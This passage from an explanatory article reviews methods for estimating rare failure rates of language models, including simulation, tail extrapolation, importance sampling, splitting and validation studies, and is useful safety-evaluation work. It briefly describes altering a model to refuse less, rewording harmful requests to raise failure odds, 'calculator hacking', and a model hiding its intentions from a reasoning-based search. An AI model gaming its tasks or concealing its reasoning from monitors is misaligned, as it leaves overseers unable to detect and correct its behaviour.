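Simulation is harder when a model works with files and websites, because letting an untested model change real ones would be dangerous. For coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the results of each action. When this model had access to the original code, records of past actions and read-only network services, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

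Even a perfect simulation would be limited by its size. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone questions

A test normally records only whether the model failed. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a failure. A question that has never produced a failure may have a failure probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and this difference helps in estimating how often rarer failures occur.

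Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast the worst question in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the most failure-prone questions

share of questions with a failure probability above p ≈ C · (−ln p)ᵏ

The method estimates C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set and then extends the curve.

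Suppose the 1 in 100 questions most likely to produce a failure each have a failure probability, p, of at least one in a billion, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least one in a million. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 20.7 to 13.8. If it falls by another third for each further factor of ten, the top 1 in 10,000 questions have a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 100,000 have at least 0.2%. A developer could therefore predict a problem before it appeared in any test answer.

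Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To avoid sampling huge numbers of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence for each substance.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the questions. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

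A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which questions are in the test set. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, because they needed to check the answer. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extrapolation, a thousand times further than they tested.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures common by drawing answers from an altered model, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate is

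(1/k) · [sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful answers]

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model once in five. If the alteration made every harmful answer 2,000 times more likely, each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model contains about 100 harmful ones, which count as 0.05 failures in total. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

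In practice, the factor differs between answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes each token 10% more or less likely, the probability of a 100-token answer can change by a factor of more than 10,000. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they could mix the altered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings they expected to give the most stable estimates.

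Researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to give similar estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

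The comparison with plain sampling left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 plain samples, so it provides little evidence about failure rates well below 1 in 10,000. Outsiders also cannot use the method on most commercial chatbots because it needs access to the model's parameters.

### Breaking a rare event into stages

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, for example, a researcher could first find the length that one answer in ten exceeds. The next stage looks only at prompts that pass this length and finds the length that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

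P(failure) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2, given stage 1) · P(stage 3, given stage 2) · …

After each stage, the method keeps the cases that passed and makes slightly changed copies of them, accepting only copies that also pass. This refills the sample with cases that are close to failure.

Six stages of one in ten give a rate of one in a million. With 1,000 independent draws at each stage, the squared relative error of one stage is

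(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009

The squared errors of the six stages add up to about 0.054, so the overall error is the square root of that, or about 23%. Reaching this accuracy takes 6,000 draws with splitting and would take about 18.5 million with plain sampling. For an error of 10%, the ideal version of splitting needs about 32,400 draws and plain sampling needs 100 million.

Real errors are larger because the copies resemble the cases they came from. Splitting also needs a score that shows which cases are getting closer to failure. If a model can go straight from a harmless-looking answer to a dangerous one, the early stages may discard the cases that would have failed.

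*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give excessively long answers. It uses stages of 1,000 cases, with each threshold set so that about one in ten cases passed it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the cases in the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate of answers that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 calls to the model. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models.

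The prompts were computer-generated strings of tokens, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary users. When Eshra and colleagues generated the strings with a different small model, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100.

### Checking estimates against known rates

Estimates of very low failure rates are hard to check, because measuring the true rate by plain sampling would take the many runs that the estimation methods are meant to avoid. Researchers therefore test these methods on failures that are common enough to count or on models small enough to run billions of times.

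Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five splitting runs was within the uncertainty range of plain sampling. They make no claim about splitting's accuracy at rates much lower than those they checked.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same failures. Their own method applies splitting to half-written answers. It groups the answers by the model's internal state, and later by how harmful they look. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. It adjusts the weights to match, so if one answer with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0001.

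In one test, a small story-writing model had to continue a harmless story, and a toxic continuation counted as a failure. Plain sampling, with more than a million samples, gave an estimated failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With about 14,000 samples per run, one version of splitting gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, and the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.67 in 100,000.

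These averages make the methods look more reliable than they are. Estimates from individual runs of this version of splitting varied by about 2.1 in 100,000, which is more than the rate itself. It was as accurate as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied by 3.7 in 100,000, while those from plain sampling with the same budget would vary by about 2.9. The choice of groups also matters a lot. When Liu and colleagues assigned half-written answers to groups at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

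The next table shows results for harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, from five runs of 1,024 samples each. Twisted SMC is an earlier method that trains a helper to steer sampling towards failures.

| Kind of request | Rate from 10,000 plain samples | Twisted SMC | Angell and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
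| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

All three methods underestimated the first two rates. For illegal goods, one method found no failures and another estimated more than twice the reference rate. The first two failures are common enough that a single run of plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have an error of less than 20%, so the special methods had little room to improve on it.

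### Why a correct average can mislead

Importance sampling and the method of Liu and colleagues are unbiased, meaning their estimates would average to the true rate over infinitely many runs. A single run can still give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a method gives zero in 99 runs out of 100 and a hundred times the true rate in the other. Its average is correct, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly conclude that the failure never happens.

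*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found this problem at much lower rates. The paper estimated how often a particular token would be a small model's first choice when the input was random. Earlier researchers had run each of these one- to four-layer models on about 4.3 billion inputs, which provided reference rates down to one in a billion. Importance sampling methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and estimated the rate as zero. A method that recombined parts of the models' internal states avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The paper's own version of splitting was closer to the true rates on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

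The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. Splitting usually scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates counted much more. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a developer checking for catastrophic failures may prefer an overestimate, while one who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer splitting.

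*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for rates below one in ten million. The researchers used importance sampling but trained the altered model to produce the failure, and adjusted the training whenever the weights became unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known rates, some as low as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

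For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the smaller model's estimates were, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million. Each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. A rival method, which explored answers by making small changes to them, found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

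Many of these events were simple enough for a program to recognise, such as the appearance of certain tokens, because Yang and colleagues needed reliable reference rates. A harmful plan can take many forms, and an altered model that has learned only some of them will usually give an estimate that is too low.

### When the mix of users changes

A failure rate is an average over the ways people use a model. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations about one unusual topic and never in others. If the topic makes up 0.1% of conversations, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000,000. If a news event raises the topic's share to 1%, the overall rate rises to 1 in 100,000, although the model has not changed.

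Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to ChatGPT's instructions. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but even these cannot show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

To measure the effect of using an outdated mix, they also replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. This result is useful to outside researchers, who can't see private conversations. But it concerns ordinary chats, and the error could be much larger for agents that use tools.

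### When someone is trying to cause a failure

All of these estimates assume that questions or answers come up at random, but an attacker can choose a question and repeat it. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who tries it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Rewording can help an attacker even more. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, an open model, rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is far too low to check, but they confirmed by plain sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner.

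A low failure rate in ordinary use is no evidence that a model can resist attack. Developers still have to search directly for failures that attackers could cause, as they do when training classifiers against jailbreaks.

### Failures that nobody has defined

Every estimate needs a rule or grader to decide what counts as a failure. As with crisis conversations, even a low rate of false alarms can make a rare failure look many times more common than it is. Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release won't reveal this error, because the same grader makes the same mistakes both times.

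OpenAI's automated search is meant to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. In a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new kind the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. The search also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, so it could miss misbehaviour by a model that had learned to hide its intentions.

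If developers later widen their definition of a failure, they may have to repeat the estimate. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure and reusing the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method and Twisted SMC then gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on the most toxic stories. The estimates from splitting mostly stayed within a few per cent of the reference rate, because all the text used in splitting came from the original model.
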